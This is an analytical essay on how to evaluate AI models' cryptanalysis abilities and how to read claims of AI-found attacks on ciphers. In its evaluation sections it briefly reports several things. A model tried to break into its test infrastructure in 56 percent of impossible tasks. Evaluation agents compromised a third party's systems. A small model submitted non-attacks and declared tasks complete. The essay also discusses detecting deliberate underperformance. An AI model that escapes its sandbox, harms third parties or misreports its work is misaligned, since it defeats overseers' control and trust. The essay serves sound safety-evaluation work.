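In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, partly to give defenders time to act, but they did not describe the tests. A good test is hard to build because the same model can look harmless or formidable depending on how someone tests it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, as Anthropic noted at their launch. Fable 5's safeguards kept it out of CryptanalysisBench, where Mythos 5 scored highest. An evaluator with access only to Fable 5 could have reported that the model did nothing dangerous.

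### Starting from the decision

A laboratory might use the evaluation's results to decide who can access a model, whom to tell about an attack, or how quickly to replace an algorithm, and each decision depends on a different measurement.

| Decision | What the evaluators need to measure |
|---|---|
| Release the model to everyone | What a customer can achieve with the safeguards on and an ordinary budget |
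| Restrict the model or guard it more closely | What an insider or thief could achieve with the safeguards off |
| Disclose an attack | Whether the attack is correct, and which products use the algorithm |
| Replace an algorithm sooner | What the attack costs compared with the budgets of likely attackers |

Evaluators should write down in advance which result would change the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticizes Anthropic's November assessment of biological risk for not doing this. The scores went up and the company judged them still too low to matter, but readers could not tell what score would have been high enough.

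A fixed number can miss a dangerous result that takes a form nobody listed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines fixed scores with judgment. The company sets scores in advance for its automated tests, and an internal safety group then weighs those scores with other evidence and can ask for a deeper investigation.

Evaluators also need to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. Requiring evaluators to rule out a capability is cautious, but applied literally to cryptography it would block every model, because a failed search cannot prove that no attack exists. A workable rule has to include a search budget. For example, a laboratory could treat a model as below the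 threshold if 20 attempts at a given cost find no practical attack on any algorithm on a list.

### What the published thresholds cover

Under its framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The two cybersecurity levels are:

- **High:** The model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice.
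- **Critical:** The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

Neither definition mentions cryptanalysis. A practical attack on a widely used cipher would probably count as Critical, since it would compromise many systems at once. But a model could reduce the number of operations needed to break that cipher from 2^128 to 2^90 without reaching either level, even though the cipher's users would want to know.

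Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concerns software. The model got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and it found new flaws in a browser and an operating system in expert-led tests. OpenAI does not mention cryptanalysis in the announcement.

Anthropic's documents have a similar emphasis. The summary of its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists four cybersecurity tests, none of which covers cryptanalysis. The threshold changes listed in its *Risk Report* (2026) concern the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Both documents appeared after Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES in July.

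OpenAI tracks a capability as a separate category if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cryptanalysis, a practical break of a widely used algorithm could plausibly cause that much damage. Some of the harm would be impossible to undo, because nobody can re-encrypt messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Measurability is the hardest criterion to meet, because evaluators can automatically check only the attacks that they can run.

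There is a reasonable case against a separate category for cryptanalysis. The cybersecurity levels probably already cover a practical break, and results that endanger nobody, such as a faster attack on seven-round AES, might trigger a separate threshold. OpenAI has an intermediate option, the research category, for capabilities it studies without a settled threshold. It puts nuclear weapons there, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. Cryptography would be easier to study, since the algorithms and most known attacks are public.

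### Separate scores for separate layers

An evaluation should give a separate score for each layer of a cryptographic system, because each needs its own tasks, checks and comparisons.

| Layer | Task | How to confirm a success | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Recover keys from reduced-round versions | Run the attack on new keys | The best published attack |
| Complete scheme | Win a security game | Repeat the game with new keys | Attacks found during standardization |
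| Program code | Find flaws in a library | Reproduce the fault and ask the maintainers | Fuzzing and earlier audits |
| Device | Recover a key from power measurements | Repeat the attack on a second chip | Template attacks |
| Protocol | Find a run that violates a stated goal | Check the run with a tool such as Tamarin | The same tool without a language model |

Separate scores for each layer help defenders choose a response, since a patch can repair code but not a broken primitive. Someone who only wants to know whether a model can get at encrypted data might prefer a single total, because an attacker doesn't care which layer fails.

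Even within one layer, evaluators have to sort successes by cause, as Fluri and colleagues did when they separated design flaws from coding errors and from weaknesses introduced by scaling a scheme down. Sorting can also reveal trends that are hard to see in the total. On schemes with known breaks, genuine cryptanalysis accounted for just over half of the successes of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about four fifths of those of Mythos 5, so the stronger model had improved at cryptanalysis by more than one would infer from its total.

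How to classify a success is sometimes debatable, for example when the specification allows an insecure program. Two reviewers could classify each success independently, without knowing which model produced it, and publish the cases where they disagree. At least one reviewer should have no connection with the developer.

### Choosing the targets

If the targets are too easy, the strongest models all get full marks, as happened with the test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent. If they are too hard, every model gets zero. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a cybersecurity test by an outside evaluator that avoids both problems. It uses real systems without planted flaws and grades them by difficulty from Easy to Elite. Astra did better than its predecessor on the first three grades, but most Medium and Hard targets remained unsolved and neither model solved an Elite one, so the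 test can still register a large improvement.

A cryptographic test could use a similar range.

| Targets | What a success would suggest | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Schemes with old published attacks | The model can turn an attack into a working program | It remembers the attack |
| Schemes broken after its training data ends | It can work out an attack | The attack leaked early, or is easy |
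| Reduced-round versions with only theoretical attacks | It has outdone the specialists | The test version is weaker than intended |
| Full-strength standards | It has broken a cipher in use | The test has a fault, which is far more likely |

Counting only the rounds a model can break is a coarse measure, because attacking one more round of AES takes so much more computation that a model could improve enormously without reaching it. A more informative measure is how many times the model has halved the computation required by the best published attack. By that measure, Anthropic's attack on HAWK-256 scores 26, and its attack on seven-round AES scores between 8 and 10. The evaluation should report data and memory separately, because an attack can save computation and still require an impossible number of encryptions, as the AES attack does.

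The test should also include some impossible tasks, such as one in which the evaluators have secretly replaced the cipher with a random function. If a model wins on such a task, the test has a loophole. These tasks also show how a model behaves when it is stuck. In the study by Fluri and colleagues, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 often submitted something that was not an attack, such as an all-zero key, and declared the task complete. OpenAI did something similar with the hardest tasks from a hacking test. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure in 56 percent of these trials, and Astra never did.

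### Memory, experts and standard tools

New keys prevent a model from passing by memorizing answers, but it may still remember the method. The best control is an attack published after the model's training data ends, like the one on AIMer that Fluri and colleagues used. Similarly, because Astra might have seen the flaws in the public test, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that became public between June and August 2026.

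Such controls stop working once a new model trains on them. Evaluators could replace them by asking cryptographers to share unpublished attacks. That would give the cleanest test of originality, but few researchers may want to show an unpublished result to a company whose model could improve on it.

A model that only remembers published attacks can still be harmful, because an attacker can use a remembered attack just as easily as a new one. But anyone can look up a published attack, so such a model adds mostly speed and convenience. The distinction between remembering attacks and devising them matters more for predicting how the model will perform against an algorithm that nobody has broken.

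To measure what the model adds, evaluators need to know what people and standard tools achieve without it. The 2024 tests on learning with errors, for example, left out the strongest conventional attack, which made machine learning look better than it was. A fuller comparison would have three groups: specialists with their usual software, specialists who can also use the model, and the model alone. All three would get the same targets and time.

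Specialists are scarce, and original cryptanalysis can take months, so few evaluators could do this for every task. An easier method is to ask experts how long they would have needed. Mowshowitz quotes a biology exercise in which graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it. For an earlier model, the estimate was 8.4 days. These estimates depend on people guessing about work they did not do, but in cryptography, evaluators can check the guesses against the published record of how long attacks on similar ciphers took to find.

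### Why a model may score low

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, but there are several other explanations to rule out first.

| Cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives up | Claude at first declined to look for better attacks on AES | Try several prompts and read the logs |
| Safeguards block it | GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 in CryptanalysisBench | Test a version without the safeguards |
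| Another model answers | Fable 5 passed hard tasks to Opus 4.8 | Record which model produced each answer |
| Time runs out | Mythos 5 solved more tasks in 16 hours than in two | Raise the budget until the score levels off |
| The tools fail | A frozen terminal ends the attempt | Repeat the attempt and report the failure |
| The model underperforms on purpose | No confirmed case in these cryptographic tests | Compare its reasoning with what it submits |

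Rerouting is particularly easy to miss. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), users thought Fable 5 had become less capable in July, until an outside tester found that a safety filter was sending its hardest tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8. The safeguards can also affect work that has nothing to do with hacking. By paddo's account, they lowered Fable 5.1's score on a test of such command-line tasks by about five points.

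Ordinary technical faults can make a model fail for reasons unrelated to its ability in cryptography. In their instructions to the models, Fluri and colleagues describe a frozen terminal as the most common reason for failed attempts. They also warn that running too many tasks at once slows the models' responses and may lower scores.

Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators should test a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds, using the most capable settings and the best available supporting software. The company treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because better methods may appear later. If a model may be hiding its ability, OpenAI would either find a method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper estimate.

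For cryptanalysis, evaluators could base that estimate on the number of tasks in which the logs show that the model identified a workable attack, whether or not it delivered a working program. In the benchmark, this count would have predicted most of what Mythos 5 gained with more time.

Prompts need the same care. The benchmark's instructions liken a model that refuses a task to a chemistry student who refuses to titrate an acid. They also describe every algorithm as breakable, which may encourage models to persist, but also to look for loopholes. Evaluators could run each task with two or three different prompts and report the results separately to show how much the wording matters.

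These measures may exaggerate the danger of releasing a model, since few attackers have a version without safeguards, $100,000 to spend and a researcher to keep the model going. Evaluators can address this by reporting results at several budgets, such as $100, $10,000 and $1 million, with and without safeguards. Readers can then pick the case that resembles the attacker they are worried about.

Each result should therefore come with a record of effort:

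- the number of attempts, including abandoned ones
- the tokens, hours, machines and money spent on them
- the supporting software and the papers available to the model
- every human prompt, marked as either encouragement or technical advice
- the hours that people spent checking the result

The distinction between kinds of prompt matters because a single technical hint can turn a failure into a success. Cost figures in dollars go out of date as prices fall, so a record of tokens and processor-hours will stay useful for longer.

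### How often guessing looks like success

A single win is convincing in a key-recovery game because a random guess practically never succeeds. But when the attacker has to tell which of two messages was encrypted, a guess is right half the time, so Fluri and colleagues count an attack as successful if it wins at least 17 of 20 games.

Twenty coin flips have 2^20, or 1,048,576, equally likely outcomes. Exactly 17 wins occur in 1,140 of them, 18 wins in 190, 19 wins in 20, and 20 wins in one. Guessing therefore reaches the passing score of 17 in 1,351 outcomes, or 0.13 percent of the total. The risk of passing by chance is small for one attempt but grows with repeated attempts.

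| Guessing programs submitted | Expected false successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.13% |
| 200 (100 tasks, two attempts each) | 0.26 | 23% |
| 1,212 (606 tasks, two attempts each) | 1.6 | 79% |
| 6,060 (the same for five models) | 7.8 | over 99.9% |

The lower two rows use the size of CryptanalysisBench, which has 606 tasks when each weakened version counts separately. These rows are worst cases. Many of the tasks involve finding a key, a forgery or a collision, where guessing doesn't work, so the number of false successes is probably far smaller. But counting a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeds nearly doubles the risk of a false success on each task.

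Evaluators can screen out most false successes by repeating every apparent success with 20 new games. A guessing program passes both rounds about once in 600,000 times, so 6,060 of them would produce about 0.01 false successes on average. The second round adds little computing time because only the apparent successes need it.

The opposite error, failing an attack that works, is harder to fix. An attack that wins 75 percent of games is a serious break by the formal definition, yet it usually fails the 17-of-20 rule. The table shows how often attacks of different strengths would pass. The passing marks for longer tests keep the chance of passing by guessing at about 0.1 percent.

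| True rate of winning | 17 of 20 games | 66 of 100 games | 231 of 400 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.13% | 0.09% | 0.11% |
| 60% | 1.6% | 13% | 83% |
| 75% | 23% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 87% | almost 100% | 100% |

Fluri and colleagues stopped at 20 games because computing time grows in proportion to the number of games. That is defensible for a test of immediate danger, since a weak distinguisher rarely exposes anyone's data. An evaluation meant to give early warning should use more games, because weak distinguishers often come before stronger attacks.

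Evaluators also have to choose between the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59 percent on one test and solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once on another. The second measure is closer to what matters in a practical attack, because an attacker can keep trying and will know when they have succeeded. Evaluators still need the average to estimate how much those attempts would cost.

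### Attacks that nobody can run

An evaluation that ignores theoretical attacks would lose much of the warning they can give. The collision attack on SHA-1, for example, was theoretical for 12 years before anyone ran it. CryptanalysisBench counts only practical attacks, and one can argue that a test of danger should do so because a theoretical attack doesn't expose anyone's data.

Evaluators can check a theoretical attack with a series of tests, starting with those that take the least effort. They first run the attack on small versions of the cipher and compare the success rate and running time with the model's predictions. They should test several sizes, because a mistake may show only in how the running time grows. This is how Saarinen found the fault in the claimed polynomial-time attack on HAWK. Evaluators can also test each stage of the attack separately on the real cipher by supplying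 the correct result of the previous stage. Neither check is conclusive, since a small version may have regularities that the full cipher lacks, and stages that work separately may not work together.

A formal proof, which Fluri and colleagues suggest for such attacks, can establish much more. Unlike in ordinary research, the evaluators can write the theorem before the test and leave only the proof to the model, so the model can't prove a weaker statement than the one it claims. However, many attacks on symmetric ciphers depend on assumptions that nobody knows how to prove, such as that different rounds behave independently. The evaluators would have to allow these assumptions explicitly, and the result would be only as reliable as those assumptions.

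Expert review is the most flexible method and the hardest to scale. Checking the attack on seven-round AES took two people nearly a month. At that rate, checking ten similar claims would take about 20 person-months, and a model can produce them much faster. Anthropic predicts that people who validate results will become the bottleneck in academic cryptography. Evaluators should set aside money for review before testing begins and send experts only the claims that pass quicker checks.

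A claimed attack should count as unconfirmed and stay out of the total until the review is complete. The report can list how many claims have reached each stage, since a rise in unconfirmed claims that pass the small-scale tests would be worth knowing about.

### What a failed search can show

CIRG's request that laboratories report unsuccessful searches also covers the effort behind them, which matters because a few failures rule out very little. Suppose a model makes 20 independent attempts on a cipher and all of them fail. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^20. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives

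p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

A model that succeeds in 14 percent of attempts would still have a 5 percent chance of failing 20 in a row.

| Failed attempts, no successes | Highest true rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

CryptanalysisBench could record at most two failures for a model on any one scheme, and a model that breaks the scheme three times out of four could still fail twice. The benchmark can still compare models well, because it adds up results over hundreds of tasks, but it provides little evidence about whether a particular scheme is safe from a particular model.

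Larger searches are expensive. If each attempt cost $100,000, as the HAWK and AES projects did, 20 failures would cost $2 million. An attacker with a 14 percent chance of success per attempt would expect to spend about $720,000 on a break, which many governments could easily afford. Lowering the upper bound on the success rate to 1 percent would take about 300 failed attempts and $30 million.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the same prompt leads the model to give up each time, 20 failures are hardly better evidence than one. The limit of 14 percent then applies only to that model with that prompt, software and budget, and a different setup could succeed on the first attempt.

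A positive control makes a null result more convincing. Evaluators run the same setup on a comparable cipher that has a recent attack the model can't have seen. If the model finds that attack in most attempts, its failure on the real target is some evidence that it can't attack that cipher. If it misses the known attack too, the null result mainly shows that the setup was too weak.

Laboratories could also register their targets and budgets with an outside body before they start. Otherwise a company can publish three successes and leave out 50 failures without anyone knowing. Each entry would need only a few lines, with details such as the cipher and number of rounds, the model, the number and cost of attempts, the general approaches tried, and the result of the positive control.

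One risk of publishing null results is that readers may mistake them for proof of security. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable. Detailed logs could also give an attacker a promising idea that the model abandoned too early. A summary of targets and effort avoids most of that risk while still giving cryptographers what CIRG asked for.

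### Keeping the test from doing harm

According to OpenAI, agents in a hacking evaluation compromised a third party's systems in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. CryptanalysisBench relied on instructions and log checks to keep models from looking up the algorithms online, but a test of more capable models should enforce such rules technically. Isolation can lower scores if it cuts a model off from the research literature, but evaluators can put a library of papers inside the test environment, as Anthropic did for the HAWK project.

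The evaluators should agree on a disclosure plan before the first attempt, while nobody has a finding to protect. For HAWK, Anthropic told the designers first, consulted academics and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. That worked well for a candidate that no product used. An attack on a deployed algorithm may affect thousands of organizations, and none of them can fix it alone. In July, Anthropic asked academia, government and industry to consider what researchers should do in that case, and by December it faced that question about its own unpublished findings.

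A disclosure plan should state who is told first, who can delay publication and when the delay ends. Telling a government first gives the owners of critical systems an early start, but it may also give an intelligence agency a weakness to exploit. Including a standards body and reviewers from more than one country would reduce that risk, but more people could then leak the result.

A laboratory can keep an attack secret by putting the methods in a restricted report, and still publish the scores, the effort, the rules for passing and the opinion of outside reviewers. This is harder when there are only a few targets, because attackers can learn where to look from a high score on one of them. Grouping targets by type would help.

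Outside reviewers need access to the model as well as to the results. OpenAI's framework lets the company decide when a release needs deeper testing, and provides for independent evaluation in those cases if suitable evaluators are available. Fluri's team could test Mythos 5 only because some of its members work at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has since described a program through which cybersecurity organizations can apply for access to the less restricted model. Cryptographers could use a similar program if its terms let them publish unfavorable results.

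Publishing the test also carries risks. A public benchmark gives attackers ready-made software for using a model to attack a cipher. It can also improve the models it is meant to measure, because tasks that can be checked automatically are convenient for training. However, most of the schemes in CryptanalysisBench are rejected candidates that few products use, and designers can run the same software on new schemes before anyone adopts them. Publication also lets outsiders correct the test, as Karenin and colleagues did with the benchmark on learning with errors.

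Evaluators could publish the software and the older tasks while keeping a set of recent tasks private. Each year they could replace the private tasks and release the old ones with the models' logs, leaving out anything that affects an algorithm still in use. Outsiders could then check the scores about a year late. This would be too late to influence the release of the model tested, but it would help them judge whether to trust the laboratory's tests of the next one.

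## Which results would show a real change

Most people learn of a new attack from an announcement rather than from a test with rules fixed in advance. Announcements tend to give the most impressive number and leave out what readers need to interpret it.

### Questions for any announcement

1. Do people use the target, and does the attack work on the full-strength version?
2. Is the cost practical, theoretical or asymptotic?
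3. Could a real attacker get the access that the attack needs?
4. Has anyone outside the team checked it?
5. Which part of it is new?
6. What did people contribute?
7. How many other targets did the team try?

The amount of computation an attack needs causes the most confusion. Knodel points out that weakening a mathematical assumption doesn't necessarily break a standard that relies on it. Even a proof that P equals NP might change little in practice, because the resulting algorithms could be too slow to use.

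Readers also need to know what the attack achieves. In an August 2026 talk, Saarinen discussed a new distinguisher for McEliece public keys and remarked that everyone was already acting as if it broke Classic McEliece. Saarinen had found no convincing evidence for or against a break. Classic McEliece's security proofs don't rely on its public keys looking random. The distinguisher's inventors only sketched a way to extend it to decrypt messages, and could not test the full method on the kind of code that Classic McEliece uses.

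An attack that needs very little data can still require unrealistic access. The attack on SpoC uses only two encryptions, but the attacker chooses the nonces, values that should differ for every message and that the sender would normally pick.

Novelty is often a matter of degree. Birch called the HAWK attack "genuinely new mathematics". The model found a new symmetry, but van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already shown that knowing such a symmetry would halve the scheme's bits of security.

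How much people contributed affects who could repeat the work. If a specialist supplied the main idea, an attacker with the same model but no specialist might fail. If people only chose the target and kept the model working, as with seven-round AES, many more attackers could try.

### Why a single score would mislead

During the rumors about RSA in November, America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) graded the evidence on a public scale:

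| Grade | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Low | Rumor only |
| Mixed | A published method or laboratory statement that nobody has independently checked |
| Credible | A method that outside cryptographers have checked, or a repeatable demonstration on a non-trivial key |
| Confirmed | Repeatable breaks of real-size RSA keys |

On November 29 the rumor's grade was Low. The scale works well for a rumor, because repeating the rumor can't raise the grade. But a single scale can't express both how sure we are of a result and how much it matters. The factoring of RSA-896 in September arguably meets the standard for Credible, since an 896-bit key is not trivial. *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that the factoring involved no new algorithm, so it gives no reason to think that 2048-bit keys are weaker than before.

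The size of an improvement is also a poor score. If someone reduced the number of operations needed to attack a cipher in daily use from 2^80 to 2^74, the gain would be only 64-fold, but it would shorten the attack from 38 years to seven months on a million machines that each do a billion operations a second. The attack on HAWK-512 is a four-trillion-fold gain, but recovering the key is still far from feasible.

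Results from different methods don't form a single trend either, so an average wouldn't describe the progress of any one method. Saarinen separates machine learning cryptanalysis, which trains a network on a cipher's outputs, from AI cryptanalysis, in which a language model studies the algorithm. Networks trained on Speck32/64 have advanced by about one round since 2019. Anthropic says language models went from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed in a single year.

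### The questions applied to seven results

| Result | Target | Cost and access | Outside check | New part and human part | Verdict | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speck distinguishers | At most 9 of 22 rounds | Practical; chosen plaintexts | Yes; other teams explained the signal | Better use of known differences; experts built the attacks around the networks | Real but modest progress | Whether networks can get past nine rounds |
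| Side-channel attacks | Full-strength ciphers on particular chips | Practical; physical measurements and usually a similar device | Partial; many results are hard to reproduce | Better analysis of known leaks; experts collect data and tune networks | A threat to some devices, not to the ciphers | Results on well-protected commercial products |
| SpoC | Full strength, but never a standard | Two encryptions with chosen nonces | The attack wins against new keys, and two models found it | Apparently a new flaw; no human help during the attempt | A genuine break of a little-studied design | How closely experts had examined the scheme |
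| HAWK | A candidate that no product used | Hours for the test version, infeasible for full-size keys; public key only | Yes; the designers withdrew the scheme | A new symmetry combined with known methods; a supervisor from outside the field | The strongest published result against a serious candidate | How many other schemes Anthropic tried |
| Seven-round AES | 7 of 10 rounds | Theoretical; 2^105 chosen plaintexts | Anthropic consulted academics, but nobody can run the attack | A new step in an attack from 2013; people supplied persistence | A modest research advance | A computer-checked proof or a full independent review |
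| Lattice algorithm | Two standards in use | Asymptotic; over 2^1000 quantum operations | Initial expert review and Lean proofs | A new use of lattice structure; human part unclear | Important in theory, no present threat | Whether the cost can fall far enough, and a human check of the Lean statements |
| Withheld findings | Unnamed cryptography in use | Unknown | The US government has the findings; no outside review is public | Unknown | Probably real, of unknown severity | Target, cost and access |

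None of the seven combines a practical attack, realistic access, an outside check and a flaw in a deployed algorithm. Side-channel attacks come closest, but they depend on the chip. The withheld findings might meet all four conditions or only the last.

The attack on SpoC is the only one found by language models for which we know the number of other targets. CryptanalysisBench contains 135 schemes at full strength, and language models have exploited design flaws in at least five of them, or about 4 percent. Nobody can calculate the same rate for the attacks on HAWK and AES.

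### Signals, from strongest to weakest

A practical attack on a deployed primitive would matter more than any other result, because it would endanger real data and outsiders could confirm it within hours or days. Before accepting it, they would need to rule out a faulty program, poor random numbers, a key that is too short, or a known method running on more computers. They could generate full-size keys with two unrelated programs, run the attack on both sets, and compare the amount of computation with what the best known method needs. Factoring RSA-896 would not be enough, because a known method could do it with more computers.

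Repeated design-level breaks of well-studied schemes would be the next most important sign. HAWK is the only clear case so far, and its break may reflect a weakness already present in the scheme rather than a real change. Ducas told Leiden University that HAWK's designers had deliberately pushed for maximum efficiency and "went one step too far". According to van Gent and Pulles, Luo and colleagues had already found a different symmetry in 2024 that broke one of HAWK's original security assumptions, and the designers rewrote the assumption to exclude it.

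People also break candidate schemes without AI. Several proposals in NIST's earlier post-quantum process turned out to be insecure, and Saarinen's talk covers five recent algebraic attacks on McEliece-type schemes. A real change would therefore have to mean a higher rate of breaks. Bad luck or a weak choice of target would no longer be a good explanation if language models broke three of the eight other signature schemes that reached the third round with HAWK, including some with no history of near misses.

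Attacks that reach more rounds of unrelated ciphers come next. An advance on AES, which uses a substitution table, would be more convincing if the same model also made progress on Speck, which uses addition. Anthropic's July attacks on seven rounds of AES, 13 of LEA and six of Serpent don't show this. They all required fewer resources than earlier attacks but didn't reach more rounds.

An attack can break one more round of a cipher without being a real advance. Attackers can often add a round by guessing more of the key, as in the 14-round neural attack on Speck. The cipher may have had little scrutiny, or the team may have compared its attack with an outdated record. Results on reduced versions can also make progress look broader than it is. In CryptanalysisBench, Fluri and colleagues found that Mythos 5 used cryptanalysis to break hard versions of three very different algorithms: the block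 cipher Speck, the hash function Waterfall and the signature scheme Gravity-SPHINCS. However, the attacks exploited the smaller parameters in these versions. Specialists could avoid most of these problems by recording the best published attack on each cipher before a test begins.

Outside researchers can check a published attack to confirm that it is correct, or find a comparable attack with another model, which shows that the ability has spread. The second result is weaker evidence if they already knew where to look. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 both found the flaw in SpoC, but Anthropic developed both models, so they may have learned the same things in training. MiniMax's November results are better evidence that the ability has spread because they came from a different company, but its researchers could have read in July that other models had broken Blender and LOCKER through coding errors.

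A falling cost per verified result is the weakest of these signals by itself. The HAWK and AES projects each cost roughly $100,000, and many more people could afford a similar attack at $10,000. But the price could also fall because a company charges less for its model, chooses easier targets or leaves out failed projects. Faster programming with AI could also make attacks cheaper, even if models were no better at devising them. Saarinen and three doctoral students implemented three new cryptographic schemes in one to two weeks each, and Saarinen estimates that this would have taken five times as long without AI.

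To measure a real fall in cost, evaluators would have to keep the targets fixed and include the time people spend on checking, which can make up most of the cost. If checking an attack took 300 hours at $100 an hour, the result would still cost $30,000 even if the model's work were free.

### Errors in both directions

On December 2, 2026, the NSA announced that AI laboratories had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". Tangermann (2026) quoted the announcement the next day under the headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, a much stronger claim than the NSA's. He acknowledged in the article that no AI company had publicly announced a way to crack RSA or similar encryption.

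The official statements added to the confusion, though they don't necessarily conflict. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the NSA warned of "a significant threat" in its own notice, but found no immediate and widespread threat in a joint statement with two other agencies. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. In the passage Tangermann quotes, however, the NSA was describing the discoveries together with existing concerns about quantum computers, and a threat can be significant over the next decade without being immediate.

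Dismissals can also go out of date quickly. On November 28, Cook (2026) gave a reason in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* to doubt that AI laboratories were holding back a way to break public-key encryption. Recent AI successes included proofs of theorems that mathematicians already believed, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Cook argued that such a proof doesn't break encryption, and that an attack needs a new idea, which takes more creativity.

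A week later, on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they were withholding weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography that protects the internet. Cook had hedged the argument, and the companies have not claimed a practical break, so Cook's narrow conclusion may still be right. But the reasoning was already weak in November. The HAWK attack in July had required a symmetry that nobody had found, and in October OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers believed. Cook was right, though, to doubt that lattice encryption was immune to new mathematics, as Anthropic's papers showed two days after the post.

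Expert forecasts have also changed. In July, Green expected symmetric ciphers to withstand a large increase in intelligent effort. By October 14, *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) was describing a series of Green's posts as rather pessimistic about both symmetric and public-key ciphers. Schneier is more optimistic because cryptographers tend to over-engineer their designs. No one published a practical attack on a full-strength standard symmetric cipher between July and October, so Green's change of mind reflects a new expectation about AI rather than a known break.

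A claim about the public evidence on a given date is safer than a claim about what AI can do. On October 22, Birch looked for progress on the mathematics behind widely used cryptography and concluded that there was some, "but not yet where it matters most". Six weeks later, the joint statement cast doubt on whether this conclusion described what the laboratories knew, though it was still accurate about the attacks they had published.
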